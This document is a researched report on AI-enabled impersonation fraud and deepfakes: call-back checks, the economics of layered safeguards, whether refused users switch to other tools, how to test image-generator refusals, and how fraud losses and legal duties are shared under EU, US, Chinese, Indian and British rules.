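A Ferrari executive escaped a similar fraud in July 2024 by asking a question. Bloomberg reported that the executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then got a call from someone convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Asking a question like this is quicker than calling back and less awkward than making an accusation. But it fails if the answer is in an email account that the fraudster has broken into, so a correct answer shouldn't be enough to authorize a large payment.

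In an indictment announced on 5 November 2026, US prosecutors describe a scheme designed to prevent this kind of checking. They allege that three men and their accomplices used AI to impersonate chief executives and took about $129 million from companies. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the approach to one target, a New York investment bank. An employee received an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal, sent through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached. The email named an outside lawyer for the employee to call.

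The employee could consult the lawyer, but the fraudsters had chosen him, and the agreement made it seem improper to consult anyone else. A handwritten script included an answer in case the employee asked who else had signed it: the boss had expected the question, and nobody else had signed yet. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, argues that the scheme worked because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, and that the fraudsters added the second voice to stop anyone from checking. The reported losses include about $11.5 million from a British technology company and nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system. No court has convicted any of the three men on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations.

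Brinsa reports that the employee at the investment bank believed the story and authorised a transfer, but the back office stopped it. The group had sought about $2.85 million. This second control works only if back-office staff have the authority to hold a payment that a more senior colleague has approved.

A call-back can also fail when the senior person being called has been deceived, because that person will confirm the payment. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a fraud of nearly €100 million in which the bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. In such a case, staff also need to contact the lawyer through the law firm's published number and check any new account details with the organisation that is supposed to receive the money.

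Boredom also weakens call-backs, because some staff will stop making them when fraud is rare. If a firm receives 50 payment requests a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, staff will encounter a fraud about once every 200 working days on average. Payment software can help by refusing to release money until a second person has recorded the number they rang and where they found it, although staff can still enter false details.

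### When a call-back pays for itself

Ringing back on every request would waste time, so a firm needs to decide which ones deserve a call. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is fraudulent, a call costs €10 in staff time, and calls stop 80% of frauds. Checking 10,000 requests costs €100,000 and stops 0.8 frauds on average. The calls pay for themselves if the average fraud would have cost more than €100,000 ÷ 0.8, or €125,000. As a general formula:

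Break-even payment = cost of a call ÷ (share of requests that are fraudulent × share of frauds that calls stop)

A firm that knew only the size of a request should therefore ring back on payments above €125,000. In practice it also knows other details that affect the likelihood of fraud. A request to pay a new account is more likely to be fraudulent than a regular payment to an old supplier, and a demand for secrecy makes fraud even more likely. The table uses invented fraud rates to show how quickly the threshold falls as fraud becomes more likely.

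| Request | Share that are fraudulent | Ring back above |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 1 in 10,000 | €125,000 |
| Payment to a new account | 1 in 1,000 | €12,500 |
| New account and a demand for secrecy | 1 in 100 | €1,250 |

The case for calling to verify a request is clearest for very large payments. For a €5 million request, a €10 call is worthwhile unless fewer than 1 in 400,000 such requests are fraudulent. No firm could know that its fraud rate was that low, so it should always call before paying a request of this size.

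The assumption that calls stop 80% of frauds is more doubtful. If staff reliably check routine requests but skip half the calls in fraud cases, because the person making the request sounds important and impatient, calls will stop only 40% of frauds. The firm still pays for nearly all the calls, so the basic threshold doubles to €250,000. A rule that nobody can waive, including the chief executive, is therefore worth more than a slightly cheaper call.

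Delay also adds to the cost of a check. If holding up a genuine payment costs €15 on average, each check costs €25 in total and the basic threshold rises to €312,500. A firm can reduce the cost of delay by ringing as soon as a request arrives instead of waiting until the payment is due.

### Who bears the burden

Some people find these checks much harder than others. A company with a finance department can divide them among its staff, but the owner of a two-person business may have no second approver when her partner is on holiday. Someone with dementia may not remember the family phrase. A deaf customer needs a bank that offers a secure alternative to a phone call. Older people bear a disproportionate share of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, so a system that relies on every recipient being alert will leave many of the most likely victims exposed.

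Delay can also hurt people when the emergency is real. Late at night, a family may need to pay for medical treatment abroad when neither the hospital nor the bank answers the phone. Banks can reduce the harm by holding only unusual payments and keeping staff available to release genuine ones.

Geissler and colleagues note that reverse image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture online, also take time and effort each time someone checks a suspicious image. In Sudan, access is a problem too. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, points out that rumours there spread through households both online and offline, while fact-checkers publish corrections online. People without a reliable internet connection can therefore hear the false story but have no chance to read the correction.

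### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

People who learn to doubt what they see may also reject real evidence. Soon after war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. Dagalo, widely known as Hemedti, was alive and appeared in new videos. His opponents dismissed the videos as AI-generated, and notable politicians repeated the claim that he was dead.

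The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death, 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or weren't sure. Deepfake detection tools had found no evidence of fakery, but that didn't settle the argument. Mohamed thinks many people wanted the rumour to be true, some because they hoped Hemedti's death would end the war.

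Politicians can exploit this doubt, but they don't always succeed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men, but investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and classed 91.4% as distrustful of it and 1.9% as trusting. Popular replies on one social network are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion.

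When a deepfake of the army's commander circulated in March 2024, 82.1% of the replies Mohamed examined were distrustful, but only about a tenth of the reasons in them concerned AI. People more often objected to the person who had posted it, and the same habit could lead them to reject a genuine recording from that person.

Many who disbelieved Ardol argued that AI couldn't yet imitate several people talking over one another, with inside jokes and local slang. They were right about the recording, but as voice generators improve, that argument will hold for fewer genuine recordings. To defend one, a journalist will need evidence from outside the file, such as a witness who was in the room or records that place the speakers there.

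## Combining the layers and testing the result

When a fake gets past a developer's filter, a platform may still label it, or someone may expose it by making a phone call. Two mediocre safeguards can therefore work well together if the second catches fakes that the first misses.

### Multiplying the layers

If layers fail independently of one another, this formula gives the share of deceptive items that gets through all of them:

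Share getting through = (1 − coverage × catch rate of the first layer) × (1 − coverage × catch rate of the second layer) × …

Suppose half of all fraudsters who clone voices use companies that check consent, and the checks stop 60% of those fraudsters. The first bracket is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If every target has a number to ring back on, and call-backs stop 80% of frauds, the second bracket is 0.2. Multiplying the two shows that 14% of the frauds get past both safeguards. It is reasonable to treat the safeguards as independent here, because a mother's decision to ring her daughter doesn't depend on which company's software cloned the voice.

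False alarms accumulate in the same way. If an image generator refuses 5% of legitimate requests and a platform wrongly labels 2% of legitimate posts, then 6.9% of legitimate attempts to generate and post an image are either refused or mislabeled (1 − 0.95 × 0.98).

The formula overstates the protection when the same weakness defeats two layers. Someone who picks a generator that neither refuses requests nor marks its output avoids the developer's safeguards and leaves the platform with no mark to read. Jia and colleagues similarly warn that two seemingly independent pieces of evidence about a file can both fail once an AI model has regenerated the picture.

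In a hypothetical example, deceivers make 1,000 attempts to create and post a fake. For 600 of them they use services that refuse half of the requests and mark their output, and for the other 400 they use tools that do neither. Platforms label 61% of the marked items and 10% of the unmarked ones. The 61% rate comes from the September test uploads by Rijsbosch and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

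| | Services that mark output | Unmarked tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Posted and labelled | 183 | 40 | 223 |
| Posted without a label | 117 | 360 | 477 |

The formula predicts 416 unlabelled items instead of 477. Refusals cover 60% of attempts and stop half of those, so 70% get through. Without refusals, platforms would label 40.6% of the 1,000 items and miss 59.4%. The formula multiplies 0.7 by 0.594 to get 41.6%. This is too low because refusals remove only marked items, which platforms are most likely to label. Unmarked items make up 40% of attempts but 57% of what reaches the platforms, so the platforms' average labelling rate falls from 41% to 32%.

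### When refused users switch tools

Without any refusals, 594 fakes would pass unlabelled. The refusals prevent 117 of these if all 300 refused users give up. If half of those users move to unmarked tools instead, platforms will miss 135 of the 150 extra fakes, and the unlabelled total will rise to 612, which is more than if the services had refused nothing.

Without a refusal, an attempt on a marking service would have a 39% chance of passing unlabelled. If the service refuses and the user moves to an unmarked tool, the chance is 90%. Refusals therefore increase the number of unlabelled fakes when more than 43% of refused users move (0.39 ÷ 0.90).

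This threshold depends on how often platforms label fakes. If they labelled 90% of marked items, it would fall to 11%, because platforms would label nearly all the fakes from the service that users were leaving. If they labelled 40% of unmarked items instead of 10%, the threshold would rise to 65%, so better detection of unmarked content makes refusals less likely to backfire.

These figures count unlabelled items, not harm. The 43% threshold treats every labelled fake as harmless, although people often go on believing a fake after reading the label. If a label prevents a share *h* of a fake's harm, refusals reduce total harm as long as the share of refused users who move stays below

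(1 − 0.61*h*) ÷ (1 − 0.10*h*)

If a label prevents half the harm, refusals help as long as fewer than 73% of refused users move to another tool, and that threshold rises to 91% if the label prevents only a sixth. For a sexual image, a label prevents almost no harm, so refusals help unless nearly everyone moves. In the example, if half of the refused users move, deceivers make 850 images instead of 1,000.

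### What happened after tools and sites closed

A developer can't normally see what refused users do on another company's service, so the best evidence on displacement comes from websites that closed or changed their rules.

Sexual deepfakes have the longest record. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe how Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, and many members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes. That site closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. It closed after a service provider cut it off.

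Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites, 4chan and two that they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. To estimate how many posts each site's deepfake section would otherwise have had, they combined data from the site's other pornographic sections, weighted so that the mix closely tracked the deepfake section before the vote. They then compared this estimate, called a synthetic control, with the actual number of posts.

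On one unnamed site, the deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than the estimate and 111 more newly active contributors. On the other unnamed site, the section for AI-generated content had 103 more posts a week, but the sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. A 4chan board for adult requests had about 3,300 more posts a week, and 86% of a sample of its opening posts asked for synthetic sexual images of someone. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest because, with so few boards for comparison, its gap would rank first by chance one time in ten.

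These increases don't show how many MrDeepfakes users moved, since the researchers counted posts and did not follow individuals. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its users probably can't account for all 737 extra posts on one site. Activity on that site also began to rise in mid-March, before the vote and the closure. Better image generators could explain some of the growth, because they would increase posts in a deepfake section without affecting the sections used for comparison. But the study gives no sign that the law and the closure together reduced the total number of posts.

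Downloadable models also move easily between sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models on eight sharing sites whose makers advertised the models for uses that the main sites prohibit or restrict. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and about 12% were still available after the original site had banned them. When the sharing site Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of models appeared on an archive site the next day. Most of the models in the study were for sexual content in general, and only 935 were advertised for depicting real people, so the rates may differ for deepfakes.

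Civitai later banned models of real people altogether. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an estimate that about 5,000 of these models moved to Hugging Face. An earlier survey in the same paper found 33,804 on Civitai, so roughly one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Some of the rest are presumably on other sites or on users' own computers. The share of users who moved may differ, because one person can upload thousands of models.

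Grok is the best evidence that many people won't go looking for another tool. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok's account on X during 24 hours in early January 2026. TechSpot puts the combined figure for the other leading websites at 79 an hour. Those sites were already available, so most of the people using Grok this way had probably never used them. Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times (2026) that earlier "nudifying" tools were never as easy to use or as widely distributed as Grok. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because people who use a private app don't necessarily post the results.

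Studies of banned online communities also suggest that the most committed members are the most likely to stay active. After Reddit banned a conspiracy community and some members moved to a rival site, a few "zealots" drove the new group's growth, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023). Most active members of another banned community, which wasn't about conspiracies, posted less after moving. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites research showing that 15% to 20% of affected users stopped using Reddit after mass bans, but some may have continued elsewhere.

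The timing of a measurement also matters. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that when internet companies cut off the extremist forum Kiwi Farms, its users quickly moved to Telegram but returned once the forum was back. Counting users in the first week would have overstated how many moved permanently.

The evidence suggests that refusals will stop many casual users but relatively few people who deceive for a living. Learning a new tool is worth the effort for a professional fraudster, who can use it on hundreds of victims.

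In advertising, the platform itself can cause displacement. When Taiwan required advertiser verification, Meta's system sent the blocked adverts to other countries, so the fraudsters didn't have to do anything. Meta could prevent this by blocking an unverified advertiser everywhere. Its internal documents, described by Carrier Management (2025), show that verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29% in the markets that required it.

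Taiwan's government reports much larger falls over the past year, of 96% for investment scam adverts and 94% for impersonation. But it had also introduced its own AI scanner and a public reporting portal, so the falls can't be attributed to verification alone.

### A main layer and a backup for each case

A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the main layer. The choices below follow that principle.

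| Case | Main layer | Backup | Fact that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice call | Recipient, by ringing back | Model, through consent checks | Frightened people rarely ring back, even after practising |
| Celebrity scam advert | Platform, by checking advertisers before adverts run | Recipient, by checking the investment firm | Most victims now meet the scammers through private messages or calls |
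| Fake election video | Platform, through specific labels and reduced reach | Recipient, with help from reporters and fact-checkers | Most fakes in circulation come from a few hosted generators |
| Sexual image of a real person | Model, through refusal | Platform, through fast removal and fingerprint matching | Nearly all refused users move to downloadable models |

Ringing back is the first choice for the cloned-voice call because it works against any cloning tool, including one on the fraudster's own computer. However, it requires the victim to think clearly under pressure. Consent checks are a good backup because they don't depend on the victim's judgment, though they cover only some tools. If practice calls showed that frightened people rarely ring back, adding automatic holds on unusual payments would be better than giving more advice.

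For the scam advert, the platform can check every advertiser before anyone sees it. Meta's analysis in Taiwan found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much rule-breaking advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still produced a good deal. A recipient who looks up the investment firm can catch a scam from a hijacked or dishonest verified account. Carrier Management reports that Meta put the cost of verifying all advertisers at about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue, and thought it could lose up to another 4.8% of revenue by blocking unverified ones. Part of that lost revenue, though, would be money that fraudsters now pay for adverts.

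An election video reaches too many people for each of them to investigate it, so the first safeguard belongs on the platform. Marks that identify synthetic video help the platform, but they would be a poor backup because a missing mark is a common reason that platforms fail to catch a fake. A reporter who establishes where the candidate really was is a better backup, because that check doesn't depend on a mark.

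Refusals by image generators are a weaker defence when propagandists can switch to a less restrictive one. The Tow Center asked six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that they ranged from having almost no limits to being heavily restricted. But if investigators traced most fakes to a few hosted services, stricter refusals there could stop many of them before they spread.

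For sexual images, safeguards belong in the model first because showing the picture to even one other person can do harm. Refusals can also be well targeted. For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, collected about 1,600 abusive requests that X users made to Grok in one hour. More than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone. A filter for that wording would have blocked many of these requests with little effect on other users.

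The platform is a useful backup because it can remove images from any source, including downloadable models. If nearly all users who were refused moved to downloadable models, governments would achieve more by pressuring the services that support those models. Ding and colleagues map eleven kinds of technology behind these images, including search engines, app stores and payment processors.

### Testing refusals with pairs of requests

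A test of refusals should include pairs of requests that look similar but have different purposes. Testers might ask an image generator for a flood picture for a clearly marked training handout, then ask for the same picture to pass off as news. With a voice-cloning service, they can clone their own voices, then try to clone the voice of a colleague who has agreed to the test but does not record the consent phrase.

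Suppose one service refuses 80 of 100 deceptive requests and 30 of the 100 matching legitimate ones, while another refuses 60 of the deceptive requests and 5 of the legitimate ones. The first catches more deception, but the second is much better targeted, because its catch rate is 12 times its false-alarm rate, compared with 2.7 times for the first. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed fake does.

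Testers need to examine what a tool produces as well as count refusals, because refusal may not be its main safeguard. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent 400 prompts based on news headlines to three image tools every week for 18 weeks. Every prompt named a politician. OpenAI's main safeguard was automatic rewriting. It blocked only 17% of the requests but rewrote the others, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name.

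The test also showed that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a reworded version only 25% of the time. Testers should therefore try several wordings and run each more than once. Wu and colleagues recommend testing sequences of edits too, because someone can build a convincing fake through a series of small changes.

Every route to the model needs its own test. A test on X alone would have made Grok's paywall look much more effective than it was. CIR found that anyone could still use the image tool on Grok's website without logging in.

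### Following a file through the layers

To test a platform, researchers can upload harmless synthetic files, wait a day and record the labels. Some files should have intact marks, some should have gone through ordinary editing and some should come from tools that add no marks. The test should also include genuine photographs, because a test with only synthetic files can't measure false alarms. Rijsbosch and colleagues deleted their posts after checking them, which limited how many real users saw them.

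A signal should be tested on the route that files take in practice. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the chance that a checker can still recover an initially readable signal after the changes likely on that route. A watermark with a durability of 0.9 can be recovered nine times in ten. A watermark that survives cropping in a laboratory may still fail when a user downloads a video from one network, edits it and posts it on another.

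Recipient checks need practice runs. A firm can send its staff fake payment requests without warning and record how many staff call back on a number already on file. Some requests should appear to come from an impatient chief executive, because staff are most likely to approve those without calling.

Testers should also follow the same items through all the layers and count how many get past every one. Comparing that count with the formula's prediction shows whether the layers tend to fail on the same items. In the example, the gap between 477 and 416 would reveal that refusals and labels share a weakness.

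Even a careful test goes out of date. Stability AI blocked almost none of the prompts from Greene and colleagues until late October 2024, then suddenly blocked about 64%, without any clear change of policy. The stricter blocking ended two weeks after the election, so the average blocking rate for the whole period, 15%, doesn't represent either phase. Updates don't reliably improve safeguards. When Ahmed and Doyle retested six image generators in October 2026, only one company showed real safety improvements.

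A buyer should repeat the test after every major update and shortly before any important event, such as an election. It should reuse some requests so that the results can be compared, and add new ones in case the developer has fixed only the examples it has already seen.

### How much a small test can show

The 61% labelling rate comes from 36 labels on 59 uploads. If the uploads were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 48% to 72%. The researchers would have needed around 370 independent uploads to narrow it to about five percentage points either way.

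The real uncertainty is greater because Rijsbosch and colleagues posted the same 17 files on several platforms. A file with an unusual mark may fail on all of them, so four uploads of one file give less information than uploads of four different files. If each file had the same result everywhere, there would be only 17 independent results and the interval would be about 38% to 80%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between this case and the one where every upload is independent.

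This uncertainty affects the displacement example. If platforms really label 48% of marked items, refusals increase the number of unlabelled fakes only when more than 58% of refused users move. If platforms label 72%, the threshold is 31%. So even if a developer knew that 45% of its refused users moved, it couldn't tell from this test whether its refusals were reducing the number of unlabelled fakes.

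Even a generator that refuses all 60 deceptive requests in a test could still accept about 5% of such requests in general.

Using the same requests in each round makes it easier to detect a change. Suppose a generator refuses 20 of 50 deceptive requests in spring and 28 of 50 in autumn. If each round used different requests, this 16-point rise could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 19 points. If the requests were identical, the same rise could mean that the generator newly refused ten and newly accepted two. A split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, provided the testers ran each request several times, because a generator can give different answers to the same request on the same day.

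## Dividing responsibility among developers, users, platforms and recipients

A woman sees a video advert on a social network in which a famous investor appears to recommend a trading scheme. She follows the link to a private chat and, over two weeks, sends her savings to a fraudster. The fraudster made the video with a commercial generator and collected the money through an account an accomplice had opened at a British bank. The woman bears the loss unless the law shifts it to the fraudster, the generator's developer, the social network or the banks.

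### Four principles applied to the advert

A rule that charges only the fraudster will usually leave the victim with the loss, because fraudsters often work from another country under a false name and move the money quickly. Making the wrongdoer pay is still the most obvious principle, and charging anyone else first seems unfair when the fraudster lied and took the money.

A second principle is to place the loss on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set it out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that the main purpose of accident law is to minimise the sum of the harm that accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", even if that party did nothing wrong.

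Suppose adverts like this one cost a country's residents €2 million a year, and each party can use one safeguard. The figures below are invented, and the last row assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.

| Who acts | Cost of the safeguard | Share of losses prevented | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | 0% | €2.0m | €2.0m |
| Developer, by checking consent for faces | €0.2m | 10% | €1.8m | €2.0m |
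| Platform, by verifying advertisers | €0.3m | 60% | €0.8m | €1.1m |
| Banks, by delaying unusual payments | €0.5m | 50% | €1.0m | €1.5m |
| Recipients, by researching every investment | €2.0m | 70% | €0.6m | €2.6m |
| Platform and banks | €0.8m | 80% | €0.4m | €1.2m |

The platform is the cheapest cost avoider here. Recipients would prevent more fraud, but the time they spent would be worth more than the losses they prevented. Once the platform has acted, the banks' safeguard costs €500,000 and saves only €400,000, so a law that pushed every party to take precautions would waste money.

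Courts rarely have figures like these. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore proposed the more practical test of who is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. Here that is again the platform, because its staff know what verification costs and how many adverts users report, while the woman has seen only one advert.

Under a third principle, whoever profits pays. This would stop platforms from keeping money they earned from fraud, but it may not cover the victims' losses. If a platform earned €5,000 from adverts that defrauded the public of €200,000, repaying its income would leave €195,000 of losses. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that Meta ran at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudification tools after 10 September 2025, and Meta profited directly from them. The principle also extends to companies with only a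 remote connection to the harm. Indicator found that five of the top ten nudification sites used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose income from any one of them may be tiny.

The last principle is to charge a party that the victim can find and that can pay. For the advert this is usually a bank, which has a licence, an address and plenty of capital. A bank can also spread the loss among its customers. Losing €50,000 could ruin a household, but divided among a million customers it is five cents each. Calabresi treated spreading losses as a separate goal from preventing them, and the two can conflict. If banks refund every victim, the platform has less reason to check its advertisers.

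### What EU law requires at each layer

EU law gives different duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Both now face a ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this ban to the EU's AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has given explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

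A provider breaks the rules if its system's intended purpose is to make the banned material. It also breaks them if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The second test matters for general-purpose tools like Grok, whose developer could truthfully say it built the tool for something else. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system to make the banned material, so a design studio isn't liable just because its image generator has poor filters.

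Under the regulation's introductory notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The notes also say that "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, however implausible the setting, so a visible AI label presumably doesn't make a sexual deepfake lawful.

The grace period for machine-readable marks ended on the same day, so providers of older generators must now mark their output too. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the nudification ban, and €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output. In each case, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms.

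Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes visibly since August. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an example close to the scam advert. A company outside the EU that generates a deepfake of a celebrity for an advert shown in the EU is a deployer and must label it. The same duty seems to apply to a professional fraudster. It won't stop fraudsters from deceiving people, but it gives regulators another rule to enforce against those they can find.

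The AI Act's labelling duty exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's final guidelines include among their examples of exempt use deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. A supporter who posts a fake video of a candidate from a personal account therefore needn't label it, but a paid influencer posting the same video must. The May draft was stricter and, according to Conventus Law, limited the exemption for activity that affected the public. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the exemption could apply to a large share of social media users. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the exemption more narrowly.

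A platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer either. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require it. Their duties come from the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public health. That law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct obligation, although official guidance for elections recommends it. A platform that misses two-thirds of such deepfakes therefore isn't automatically breaking the law.

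These broad duties can still have consequences. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said Meta hadn't properly assessed known scam tactics, including AI-made impersonations that show public figures profiting from an investment. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, make mass reporting easier and share warning signs with banks.

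Meta can now reply, and the Commission may then fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover. That may be less than Meta earns in a year from adverts for scams and banned goods, which, according to its own documents, brought in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

### Nine nudification sites that stayed online

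*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

The reporters also tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

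Because the picture didn't show a real person, making a nude from it wasn't necessarily illegal, and the test couldn't show what the sites would do with a photograph of a real woman. The Austrian Green party nevertheless said in a press release that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards (Grüne, 2026). The test doesn't establish that, though it may well be true. The sites seemed to rely mainly on users ticking a box to say they had consent. According to the notes to the new law, systems intended for intimate images should have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent from the person depicted, and a tick from the uploader doesn't seem to meet that standard.

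Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how these sites process pictures or set up a legally protected test with photographs people donated for the purpose.

A count on the first morning is also weak evidence of whether the ban will eventually work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one missing site was under Estonian law and appeared to have been taken down. But some governments weren't ready. Grüne complained that Austria hadn't named an authority to enforce the ban, and Ireland's AI Office, which will supervise several of the largest technology companies, was only five months old.

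Regulators can also put pressure on the companies that nudification sites depend on, since large companies like Apple can't ignore a formal request the way an anonymous site operator can. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent nudification tools from spreading through their services (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*; NewsIreland.EU).

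Australia had some success by pursuing an operator directly. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* describes action by the country's eSafety Commissioner against a UK-based provider of three widely used nudification services. The provider withdrew them from Australia in November 2025. This mainly protected Australians from users within Australia, since people elsewhere could still use the services to target them.

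### Rules in the United States, China and India

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required developers whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden provenance data, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A violation costs $5,000 a day. From 1 January 2027, the law also requires large platforms to show users any standard provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly removing it. This addresses a weakness in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to add a mark but allows platforms to remove it. Camera makers must offer provenance data in devices first produced for sale from 2028.

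Since May 2025, the federal Take It Down Act has made it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether real or synthetic. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the 48-hour removal process, and they must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The law covers a synthetic image only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real one, so someone who publishes a clearly labelled fake might argue that the law doesn't apply. The EU ban leaves much less room for that argument.

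US regulators have also used older laws. After the fake Joe Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, though a state jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. The phone company that carried the calls hadn't made the recording, but it was easy to find and could afford a penalty, and it agreed to pay $1 million.

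China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the steps between creating content and viewing it. AI services must put visible labels on content that could confuse people and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check for these labels and declarations and tell viewers whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling. A user can request a copy without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months, which makes both fraudsters and satirists easier to trace.

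India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, similarly require large platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and to verify their answers. Platforms have three hours to comply with a removal order from a court or the government, which leaves little time to contest a bad one.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Providers and deployers | Not supply or use systems for the banned material; providers of other systems need adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
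| EU machine-readable marks | Providers | Mark AI output | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems |
| EU deepfake disclosure | Deployers | Tell viewers visibly | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large developers | Embed origin data and offer a detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Preserve and display provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
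| US Take It Down Act | Platforms | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | 19 May 2026 |
| China's labelling rules | AI services, users, platforms and app stores | Add, declare or check labels | 1 September 2025 |
| India's synthetic media rules | AI services and platforms | Label content; large platforms also verify uploaders' declarations | 20 February 2026 |

### Sharing the cost of fraud

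None of these transparency rules refunds the woman who lost her savings. Some countries have separate schemes that decide which companies pay for fraud.

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The receiving firm pays because it gave the criminals an account, so it has a reason to look for accounts used to launder money. Customers still have some reason to be careful, because firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund and can refuse to refund grossly negligent customers unless they were vulnerable.

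The scheme has been good at returning money. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back about 88% of eligible losses in its first nine months. Across all authorised push payment fraud in 2025, victims recovered only 61% of losses, presumably in part because the scheme excludes some payments, such as international transfers. It is less clear whether refunds prevent fraud. Losses were still rising in the first half of 2026, though they might have risen faster without the scheme. Social networks and phone companies don't contribute to the refunds, even though most cases begin on their services.

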